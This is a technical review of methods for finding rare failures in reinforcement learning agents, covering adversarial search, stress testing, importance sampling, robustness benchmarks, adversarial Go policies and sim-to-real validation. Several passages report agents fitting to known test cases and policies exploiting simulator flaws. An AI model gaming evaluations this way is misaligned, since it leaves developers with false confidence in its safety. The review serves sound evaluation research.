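For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure in the median case. The predictor took 70 minutes to train and then found a failure in 6 minutes. Screening ten times as many candidates per episode made the search about twice as fast.

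The reductions in episodes were smaller for risk estimation. Estimating the true failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 in the driving test, a 14-fold reduction, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 in the humanoid test, a 34-fold reduction. A factor of three is still a wide margin, since any estimate between one in 37,000 and one in 330,000 would count as correct for an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes.

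Better estimates also help developers choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The adversarial estimator quickly identified the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

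### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The predictor can only help if the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situations as its predecessors. There is good evidence that it did in the two tasks tested. Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure probabilities separately by running 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and the adversarial estimates approached the same values. If the predictor had missed an important type of failure, many of those estimates would have been far off.

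The replay method can miss failures. It found none in one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to cope with every recorded start but still fell from others. Becoming stronger can also make an agent fail in new ways. For example, a racing car that has learned to drive fast may skid on a gentle bend that slower versions took without trouble, so the training records would contain no crash there.

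In the example with easy and hard starts, such a gap could lead the predictor to mistake half of the hard starts for easy ones. The saving over random testing would then fall from 26-fold to 1.3-fold. A test of 1,000 episodes would have a 97% chance of finding no failures from the overlooked starts, and in that case the estimate would average half of the true value. In most of the remaining tests, one failure from an overlooked start would push the estimate to about 15 times the true value. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the test once will probably conclude that the agent is twice as safe as it is.

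Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and it protects the tester from a predictor that performs worse than random testing. The random tests don't help with failures that are both rare and missing from the training records. For the humanoid, they used a network that predicts higher failure probabilities for starts unlike any in its training data. This addresses the gap more directly, but only if the new failures come from unfamiliar starts, so it would not help with the gentle bend.

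### Searching through mazes and racetracks

A tester can also search for bad situations without a predictor, by changing the environment step by step to make the agent do worse. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) applied this to agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view. The agents did as well as people on average, but by optimising the structure of the mazes, the researchers found some in which the agents failed to find the goal.

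Those mazes could be surprisingly simple. They stayed hard for the agents after the researchers removed many of the walls, so complicated layouts alone do not explain the failures. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, explain that random sampling almost never produces mazes with such high failure probabilities.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different network architectures, possibly because the agents had trained on the same kind of maze and so had the same gaps in their experience. More varied training may close only some of these gaps. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a robot that navigated by lidar trained on several kinds of map, including mazes, and had the highest average success rate of the policies tested. It still ran out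 of time in 19.1% of mazes, because it avoided collisions but did not commit to long detours. Adding memory to the basic version of the robot's network raised the average success rate by 3.3 percentage points, with most of the gain in mazes.

The same approach can find crashes, which are more dangerous than failing to find a goal. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) trained a generative network on example environments, so that a short list of numbers describes a complete racetrack or a map of resources. An optimiser then adjusts those numbers to make the agent's reward as low or as high as possible. In a game where four agents harvest resources, the average reward was 0.61, but the search found worlds with rewards of 0.05 and 0.92. In a racing game, it found a track with many sharp corners where the agent consistently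 crashed.

They then trained new agents only on tracks where a crash was more likely than not. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, while the reward fell by 5% because the new agents drove more slowly. Many constrained methods lose much more reward.

Neither search measures how often the worlds where the agent fails would occur in ordinary use. A racetrack that always causes a crash could be one in a hundred tracks or one in a billion, and a developer would want to know which before deciding what to fix.

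### The most likely way to fail

*Adaptive stress testing* takes likelihood into account by searching for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the formal problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E,$$

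where $E$ is the set of failure states. Here the actions $a_0,\dots,a_t$ belong to the environment instead of the agent under test. They might be a pedestrian's steps or the errors in a sensor.

A second reinforcement learning agent chooses these actions. At each step the simulator applies the chosen action, lets the system under test respond, and returns the probability of what happened. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works internally. The searching agent receives a reward based on that probability and a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian either after three ordinary sensor errors in a row, each with probability 0.1, or after one extreme error with probability 0.0001. The three ordinary errors have a joint probability of 0.001, ten times that of the extreme one, so the search should favor them.

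Rewarding likely events can also lead the search away from failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the searching agent may learn to choose only ordinary events and never cause a failure. Testers often add a hint to the reward, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian, but a useful hint can be hard to devise. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, which restarts the search from rarely visited states, and found failures without any hint in road-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

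The choice of search algorithm also matters because a weak search may return a "most likely failure" that is much less likely than the real one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures with a higher probability than those found by a tree search, and found them more efficiently.

Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to check whether an update has introduced new faults. This would address a weakness of pooled records such as Waymo's, in which a fault in one release can be hard to see.

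However, the most likely failure is a poor guide to the total risk. One path to a crash with a probability of one in a million is less dangerous than 10,000 paths with a probability of one in a billion each, which together add up to one in 100,000. Adaptive stress testing would return the single path first, so it is better suited to finding faults than to estimating $p$.

### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

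To estimate a self-driving car's crash rate, a tester has to consider how other drivers behave throughout a trip as well as the starting situation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to act dangerously at well-chosen moments, then used importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

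Suppose a human driver in a certain position cuts in sharply with probability 1 in 10,000, and a driver in the trained traffic does so with probability 1 in 10. A crash that follows the cut-in has a weight of $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$. If the trained driver does not cut in, the weight is $0.9999/0.9$, or about 1.11. These weights multiply over the whole trip, so 100 such moments with no cut-in give a combined weight of about 37,000. A crash with that weight would dominate the estimate.

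Feng and colleagues keep the weights under control by letting traffic drive normally almost all the time, so most moments have a weight of exactly 1. A neural network sets only the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move.

Training that network is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes every moment without a realistic chance of a crash in the next second or so, and joins up the moments that remain. One experiment trained the traffic to cause as many crashes as possible. The method discarded 80.5% of episodes entirely and 99.3% of time steps. The traffic learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

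The next table shows how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. Reaching that precision in normal traffic takes about 30 crashes.

| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
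| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the test tracks, a real car running the Autoware driving software responded to virtual traffic, so it could "crash" without hitting anything. In the first setting, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million episodes in normal traffic. The results from the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the differences in speed at impact. This strongly supports the method in simulation, but the track results can't be checked in the same way because no one could drive 25 million tests on a physical track.

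The researchers also found that such a test could underestimate the crash rate if the traffic trained on data from its own current policy. This was easy to miss because crashes became much more frequent during training, which seemed to show that the training was working. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

The estimates are accurate only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will include only half of the crashes that cut-ins cause, and running more tests won't correct the error. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the traffic and the shape of the road, and left other conditions, such as weather, to future work.

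Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) also used reinforcement learning to make simulated traffic collide with a self-driving car, in a framework called CRASH. They aimed to find varied failures in the car's motion planner and then make the planner safer, which they call safety hardening.

### Keeping the weights small

Newer methods often limit the weight that any single failure can have. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) draws some starting states from regions where an adaptive model predicts failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the tests come from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 10. Limiting the weights also lets testers calculate an upper bound on the failure probability with a stated confidence, as the rule of three does for random tests without failures.

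*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture to test robot policies. One policy, for the four-legged Go2 robot, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated episodes. Random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to record 100 failures.

Similar methods now estimate how often language models fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures cluster in certain regions of the question space, so a sampler can gradually learn where they are. The sampler is designed to choose questions in proportion to their failure probability. This is ideal if a question always gets the same outcome, but if the outcome varies between runs and each test runs the model once, it would be more efficient to use the square root of that probability, as Uesato and colleagues do.

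*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes *under-coverage*, in which the test rarely samples some failures that matter. The estimate can then collapse even though the test produces more failures than before. Mixing in ordinary tests limits how much one unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but doesn't make such failures easy to find. In the earlier example, where the predictor overlooked half of the hard starts, no failure had a weight above 1.5, yet most tests of 1,000 episodes missed half of the risk.

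### Why the standard suites leave it out

In 2019, Kohli and colleagues called for public tools for adversarial evaluation and for some standardisation. The main safe reinforcement learning suites still score policies by their average performance over random episodes.

One likely reason is that current policies fail so often that no search is needed. If a policy goes over budget in a tenth of its episodes, as many navigation policies do, 300 random episodes are enough to estimate that rate to within 30%. Search becomes more useful when policies rarely fail, as in Tetteh and Fleming's HalfCheetah test, where 200 random episodes produced no budget violations.

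Search is also harder to standardise. Any research group can run 100 random episodes and average the costs, but the outcome of a search depends on the tester's effort and skill. The tester also needs to control the layout and have a clear definition of failure, and a cost budget doesn't automatically provide that definition. Uesato and colleagues' method also requires records of individual training episodes, which developers may not share when they share a finished policy.

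### What a fair shared test would need

A shared test would have to fix the search budget. If one policy gets 1,000 search episodes and another gets 100,000, the second will probably look worse even if it is safer. The budget should include any episodes used to train a predictor, unless every entrant supplies the same kind of training records. Otherwise, a developer could make a policy look safer by withholding those records.

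An equal budget doesn't guarantee an equally strong search. Kohli and colleagues note that many image classifiers seemed robust against weak attacks but had almost no accuracy left against stronger ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 configurations of one learned attacker. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others. A benchmark with a single fixed attacker could therefore give a high score to a policy that happens to resist that attacker. Organisers could check a search by planting known faults in a policy and counting how many the search finds.

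The search also needs to be limited to plausible situations. If it can start a car in a state where a crash is unavoidable, it will find a crash every time, however good the policy is. Uesato and colleagues avoided such starts by taking the humanoid's poses from successful runs of another agent. This ensures the starts are fair, although it may leave out some that are hard but survivable. The benchmark results should also include how likely each failing situation is to arise in ordinary use.

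Organisers would have to keep some of the failures secret. A developer who knows the exact cases can train the agent to handle them without fixing similar ones, much as one humanoid agent learned to handle every start on which it had previously failed. But keeping all of them secret would prevent developers from fixing faults, and training on difficult tracks did make Everett and colleagues' racing agents safer. A reasonable compromise would be to publish some failures, keep the rest for later tests, and run a new search on every new policy. The secret cases could still be useful for comparing policies, since Ruderman and colleagues' mazes also caused failures in agents they weren't designed for.

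The organisers would still have to decide how to turn the results into a ranking. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* averages an agent's results over the strongest fraction $\alpha$ of attacks, and different values of $\alpha$ can put different defences first. The paper recommends a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable. Organisers should choose $\alpha$ before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick a value that favours a particular method.

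## Testing under disturbances, altered physics and hostile opponents

A policy that passes an adversarial search can still fail on a floor more slippery than any in its simulator. In the searches through racetracks, mazes and traffic, testers looked for hard cases among conditions they expected. They can also go outside those conditions by adding noise to the agent's sensors, weakening its motors, changing gravity or friction, or giving it an opponent that tries to make it fail.

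### Choosing what may change

The *robust* objective is to find the policy that does best under the least favourable dynamics in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P),$$

where $J(\pi;P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$ and "inf" means the lowest value over the set. If the task has a cost budget, the expected cost must stay within it as well.

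The tester has to decide what belongs in $\mathcal{P}$, starting with which quantities vary. They can disturb the agent's observations, its actions, the physics, or the reward and cost signals, and can also delay any of them. Disturbing the reward only makes sense during training, because a trained policy doesn't use it.

The next choice is how far to vary each quantity. On their walking and running tasks, Chen and colleagues change gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. But the numerical size of a change can be a poor predictor of its effect. When they tested a model that controls two robot arms from camera images, blur that altered the images by 13% cut its performance to a third, while a brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect.

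The tester must also decide how often the quantities change. Suppose a distance sensor is typically wrong by 10 cm. If the error is new at every step, the agent can reduce it to about 2 cm by averaging 25 readings. If the error is fixed for the whole episode, averaging doesn't help because every reading is wrong by the same amount. Quantities can also change gradually. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a motor loses a fifth of its strength over 1,000 steps.

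### From the Real-World RL suite to Robust Gymnasium

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, including delays, scarce data, safety constraints and the need to explain decisions to operators. They built test environments for every obstacle except the need for explanations, using an existing set of simulated control tasks, and released them as the Real-World RL suite.

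Two leading algorithms of the time were trained on tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. Both failed quickly when one environment combined several disturbances, even though each was mild. The agents had met these disturbances during training, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failures. Results were more favourable in *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), a later suite with more realistic tasks, where standard algorithms were competitive with rule-based controllers.

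*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is more modular. It has over 60 tasks, including tasks for robot arms, humanoids and teams of agents, and nine with safety constraints. The user chooses a task, the part of the interaction to disturb, the type of disturbance and its timing. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, or a change to the robot's body or surroundings. For example, a robot's torso might grow from 0.3 to 0.5, or a second arm might get in the way of the first.

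In one experiment, a PPO agent on HalfCheetah had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 added to its observations or actions. Performance dropped quickly as the noise increased, especially if the agent had trained without noise. In another experiment, a language model received an Ant robot's current observation and reward and returned a falsified observation. This did more damage than random noise from the same range (0.2 to 0.8), and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. The language model was not specially trained for this task, so an adversary trained against the robot might do considerably more damage.

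Algorithms designed for robustness had trouble too. OMPO, which is meant to cope with changing dynamics, performed significantly worse when gravity and wind varied during training. In a door-opening task, Gu and colleagues changed the door's distance and the height of its handle together. RSC, which is designed to ignore misleading correlations of this kind, stayed stable, while ATLA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts observations, did less well. A method that protects against one kind of disturbance evidently may not protect against others.

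### Disturbing a safe-learning agent

For the safety tasks, Gu and colleagues trained two constrained algorithms on a two-legged walker. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to either the robot's actions or the cost signal it learned from. The performance of CRPO, which also appears in the CRAX comparison, deteriorated quickly. PCRPO, a related method, performed better with the noise than without it. They suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may improve the final policy.

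That may be true, but the same paper's appendix reports that both algorithms lost reward when the noise affected the robot's observations, so PCRPO's advantage doesn't establish general robustness. Random noise is also a mild way to corrupt a cost signal, because it mostly cancels out. Over 10,000 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 typically shifts the mean cost by about 0.003. A contact sensor that misses every light collision would be a harder test, because its errors would all make the agent look safer than it is.

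### RobustRLlib, the 2026 successor

RobustRLlib shares some of its developers with Robust Gymnasium and greatly expands the comparison of methods. The table uses Chen and colleagues' own count of what each suite tested. The four parts of the interaction are observations, actions, dynamics, and reward or cost.

| Suite | Year | Parts disturbed | Delays tested | Robust methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
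| Real-World RL suite | 2020 | 3 of 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Robust Gymnasium | 2025 | 4 of 4 | No | 4 |
| RobustRLlib | 2026 | 4 of 4 | Yes | 17 |

Chen and colleagues tested 273 disturbances in all. Their largest experiment compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones, using five training runs per method and 20 episodes per disturbance. They scaled the scores so that 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a very good one. Both groups scored lower under the strongest disturbances than under the mildest, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

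Part of the larger lead may come from overlap between training and testing. DR-SAC, one of the robust methods, trains on randomly varied physics, and its training range on the running tasks, 10% in either direction, matched the mildest test level. Two other robust methods trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the standard PPO agent. Chen and colleagues defend this by saying that the methods' inventors used the same training lengths, but the difference still leaves some doubt about how much of the gain comes from robustness.

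Combined disturbances were much more damaging than single ones. The strongest method that learns by interacting and the strongest that learns from recorded data both fell below half of their normal score when controlling a one-legged hopping robot under several disturbances at once, including altered masses, shoves, motor noise and delayed commands. The delay was only 8 or 16 milliseconds, but it alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over.

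The results most relevant to safety come from two simulated robots. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns kept the robot upright for a full 20-second episode only about a quarter of the time when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The other robot, an arm, had to open a drawer while keeping the strain on its joints within a budget. Chen and colleagues tested it in fourteen conditions outside the training range, such as a heavier cabinet or a more slippery handle. An agent trained with SPiDR opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes and stayed within the strain budget in 84%. An agent trained with PPO on randomised physics opened the drawer about as often but never stayed within the budget.

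SPiDR trains under a cost constraint and adds a penalty wherever its randomised models predict different next states. The other agent had no cost constraint, so its failure is unsurprising. The comparison didn't include an agent trained with an ordinary constraint, such as PPO-Lagrangian, which would show how much of SPiDR's advantage comes from the constraint and how much from the robust part.

The 84% is also an average over fourteen conditions. The failures could be spread evenly, or the policy could fail in every episode of two conditions and hardly ever in the others. This weakness is common among these suites. Chen and colleagues start from a worst-case objective, but their main scores average over disturbances. Gu and colleagues usually report performance in the original environment. A policy that scores 90 in nine conditions and zero in the tenth averages 81, although its robust value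 over those ten conditions is zero. Reporting the lowest score for each task next to the average would require no new experiments.

### Training from the edge of the safe region

An agent is more likely to cope with bad conditions if it has trained in them. Trying every condition in an uncertainty set is usually impossible, so researchers look for a manageable number of cases that can represent the worst one. *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model of the robot's physics to find such cases.

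They begin with a *safety envelope*, a region of states that the robot should never leave once it is inside. In their method it has the form

$$\Omega = \{\, s : s^\top P s \le 1 \,\},$$

where $s$ lists the robot's position, speed and so on, measured from its target state, and $P$ is a matrix calculated from the simplified model. In two dimensions this region is an ellipse. The worst cases are the states on its boundary, where $s^\top P s = 1$, because even a small push can take the robot outside. To generate them, the algorithm picks evenly spaced directions and calculates where each one meets the boundary. Training episodes then start from these states.

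The policy adds a learned action to the action of a simple controller derived from the same model. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, training took 170 episodes. The system broke its safety limits in one of them when episodes started on the boundary, and in 154 when they started from random states. With 30 training episodes, it broke them in 3 and 29 episodes, respectively.

These figures overstate the method's advantage, because the random starts were harder. Cao and colleagues drew position, speed, angle and rotation speed independently, each from the full range it takes in the envelope. The random starts therefore fill a four-dimensional box around the envelope. The envelope is an ellipsoid, which occupies at most 31% of such a box, so at least 69% of the random starts lay outside it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that many such states are physically impossible to control, so some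 of the random starts were doomed, in the terms used earlier. Drawing random starts from inside the envelope would have made the comparison fairer.

The tests after training are better evidence. The policy trained on boundary states kept the system inside the envelope from nearly everywhere within it, even when the researchers added random friction. The policy trained on random states did so from a much smaller area. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, however, a purely learned policy trained on boundary states had no safe starting states after 400 episodes. The simple controller evidently contributed much of the safety.

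Cao and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on a single worst case, walking forward at 1 m/s on snow. The policy stayed within its limits on heading, speed and body height when the robot walked backwards on a wet road, which it had not practised. This is encouraging, but one robot in a few conditions is too little evidence to tell how often a single well-chosen case is enough. If the simplified physics is wrong, the envelope's boundary may also be in the wrong place.

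### Staying safe in every sampled world

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample possible versions of the physics instead of starting states. Their algorithm, SBSRL, learns a model of the robot from data. The model is uncertain wherever data are scarce, so many different dynamics remain plausible. The ideal policy would keep its expected cost within budget $d$ under all of them, but checking infinitely many possibilities is not feasible. SBSRL draws $M$ plausible dynamics $f^1,\dots,f^M$ and requires

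$$J_C(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1,\dots,M,$$

where $\Delta$ is a safety margin.

SBSRL requires every sampled model to predict a cost within budget, which is stricter than requiring only the average to be. Suppose four sampled models predict a cost of 5 for some policy and a fifth predicts 60. The average is 16, which meets a budget of 25, but SBSRL rejects the policy because the fifth model might be the true one. As the robot collects data, the algorithm trims each sampled model to fit it. The models become more alike, so policies that were too risky at first can become acceptable.

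Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm uses, including during training, meets the budget. They model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction together with its uncertainty. They assume that the true physics differs from the initial model by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy is safe under all the dynamics that are plausible at the start. The algorithm also needs enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. If each sample has a probability $q$ of being close, then by the rule of three, 95% confidence takes about $3/q$ samples. In their bound, $q$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If $q$ were 0.1 for one variable, it would be 0.0001 for four, and the algorithm would need about 30,000 samples.

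The margin can be a problem as well. It is

$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{n}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $\zeta$ is how close the best sample must be to the true dynamics, $n$ the number of state variables, $T$ the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise. With one variable, a highest cost of 1 and $\zeta$ at a thousandth of $\sigma$, the margin is 10 for an episode of 100 steps. For the 1,000-step episodes of Safety Gym it would be 1,000, which is 40 times the whole budget.

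In practice, Vignola and colleagues used far fewer samples. With 30 sampled models, SBSRL stayed within budget throughout training on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and came close to the best possible return. A version that used only the model's average prediction exceeded the budget on both. The proof doesn't cover the main experiments, which drew a fresh model error at every step instead of using one consistent version of the physics per episode. In a comparison, both approaches had similar returns and few or no violations.

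For more complicated robots they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, so the guarantee no longer holds. They tested this version on tasks from Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite, with 25 runs per task, and it stayed within budget throughout. They also ran it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. After preliminary training on 25,000 recorded steps, the car improved over 75 episodes without exceeding its collision budget. A version that averaged the networks' predictions had higher collision costs.

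There is good evidence that joint constraints work better than average predictions, although the theory explains only part of it. The limit still applies to expected cost, so it does not control the tail of the cost distribution.

### Opponents that learn to win

A hostile opponent is the extreme case of an unfavourable environment. In the board game Go, the opponent's moves are part of the program's environment, and the uncertainty set contains every legal way of playing. The simulator reproduces the rules exactly, so a program's failures cannot be due to simulation errors.

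In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs. Their adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any human. The adversaries are not good at Go in general, but they lead KataGo into serious blunders. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

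KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness, and training it against the attack did not remove the underlying problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly: training on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack, alternating repeatedly between training attackers and defenders, and changing the design of the neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original one.

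These results strengthen the case for running a new search for adversaries against every finished policy, because some of the defended programs would have looked secure if they had been tested only against the 2022 adversaries.

### Are the disturbances realistic?

A common objection to worst-case tests is that they reward excessive caution. The car approaching a wall at 20 m/s must brake 10 m earlier to allow for a wet road than it would on a dry one. If the uncertainty set also includes sheet ice, where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², it must start braking 200 m from the wall. A designer who adds ice to the set as a precaution gets a car that drives very slowly everywhere, even in places that never freeze.

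Some published tests include such conditions. Robust Gymnasium's Ant experiments raise gravity to twice its value on Earth. One of RobustRLlib's combined tests multiplies the masses of a robot arm's parts by factors from 0.03 to 32, using ranges from earlier research. Few designers would accept a slower robot in return for protection against such changes. Testers also often vary each quantity independently, which can produce combinations that no real machine would have.

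The best reply is to fit the set to measurements. Chen and colleagues did this in part of their two-armed robot test. Logs from the real machine showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.02 radians, which correspond to the second of their four test levels. Failure at that level is therefore a serious fault, though it may not matter at the fourth. SBSRL also fits its set to data by trimming its sampled models, so it becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. Reporting the return under normal conditions next to the robust score would show any remaining excess caution.

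Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to what the set should include for wind, friction and worn motors, but not for an opponent. Before 2022, records of KataGo's games would have suggested that positions like those in the attack were too rare to worry about. The adversaries made these positions common because they could win from them. If someone may gain from making the agent fail, the set should include whatever that person is able to do.

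## Whether safety measured in a simulator holds on real machines

A policy that handles every disturbance in a suite such as Robust Gymnasium has still run only in a simulator. A real robot's motors, sensors and floor differ from the simulated ones in ways that nobody has fully measured. Because of this *sim-to-real gap*, a policy that stayed within its safety limit in the simulator can exceed it on the real robot.

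### Level, verdict and ranking

Simulated results can match real ones in each policy's cost, in whether each policy passes or fails, or in how the policies rank from safest to least safe. Suppose three policies have simulated costs of 10, 15 and 20, and the budget is 25. The table shows possible results on three different real robots.

| Real costs | Same level | Same verdict | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
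| 10, 15, 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 22, 18, 12 | No | Yes | No |
| 30, 35, 40 | No | No | Yes |

If the safety levels measured in a simulator exactly match those on real machines, the verdict on whether a policy is safe enough and the ranking of algorithms by safety will match too. If the levels differ, either the verdict or the ranking can still match without the other. A designer about to install a policy needs the verdict to match, while a researcher choosing between algorithms may only need the ranking to match.

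When a policy's cost in the simulator is just under the budget, as it tends to be after constrained training, a small difference between the simulator and the real machine can make the policy fail. On the easiest CRAX Goal task, the winning policy had a mean cost of 24.9, and it would fail if its cost were 1% higher on a real machine.

### Evidence that rankings carry over

Some recent robotics research relies only on how a simulator ranks policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares policies in a learned simulator and on a real robot, from 20 matching starting positions in each of four tasks. The simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones. The paper argues that the simulator is still useful because a policy that does much better than another in simulation will probably do better in reality too. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated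 success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, yet the simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks.

Researchers use several measures of agreement, which can give different answers. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shows whether simulated and real scores rise together along a straight line, but does not directly check the order. Spearman's rank correlation checks the order, but *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that it ignores how far apart the misordered policies are in reality. Both works therefore also use the *mean maximum rank violation*,

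$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and $N$ is the number of policies. A value of zero means that the simulator put every pair in the right order.

None of these measures detects when a simulator overestimates or underestimates every policy's success rate by the same amount. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on policies for a surgical robot, adds the average of simulated minus real success rates, which does detect this error. However, a 20-point overestimate for one policy cancels a 20-point underestimate for another in that average.

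The best evidence on ranking comes from *RoboWorld* (2026), which reran a real-world comparison of eight robot policies inside a learned simulator. The rank correlation was 0.970, about what you would get if two neighbouring policies in the ranking swapped places. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports strong agreement across six pairs of real and simulated settings, with 20 real runs per policy in each. Twenty runs are enough to tell a good policy from a poor one, but a 50% success rate measured over 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the real ranking of similar policies is also uncertain.

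Other checks rest on less evidence. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a system that ranks policies in simulation and is meant to replace real tests. Its developers compared it with reality on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. Even a random ranking of three policies of different quality is right one time in six.

All of these studies measure how well the robot does its task. A robot that puts the carrot on the plate gets the same score whether or not it knocks over a glass on the way. The studies therefore support using a simulator to compare the competence of policies, but they don't show that it ranks policies correctly by safety.

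### Policies that exploit their simulator

The policies in *DREAM* and *Interactive World Simulator* learned by imitation, so they were not rewarded for exploiting a simulator's flaws. Reinforcement learning in a simulator can teach a policy to exploit those flaws, because it makes any action that earns reward more likely, even one that works only because of an error in the simulated physics.

In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that imitates human demonstrations on a real robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, then tried five ways of improving it in simulation. The table shows average success over eight tasks, with 8 to 24 real trials per task.

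| Policy | How it was improved in simulation | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not improved | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | Reinforcement learning without limits | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual-RL | Small corrections to the base policy's actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE-DSRL | Choosing only among actions the base policy can produce | 76.1% | 79.2% |
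| SCORE | The same, plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulator did fairly well by the usual measures, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two columns and an MMRV of 8.5 percentage points. But replacing the base policy with FPO based on the simulator's results would have cut real success by more than half.

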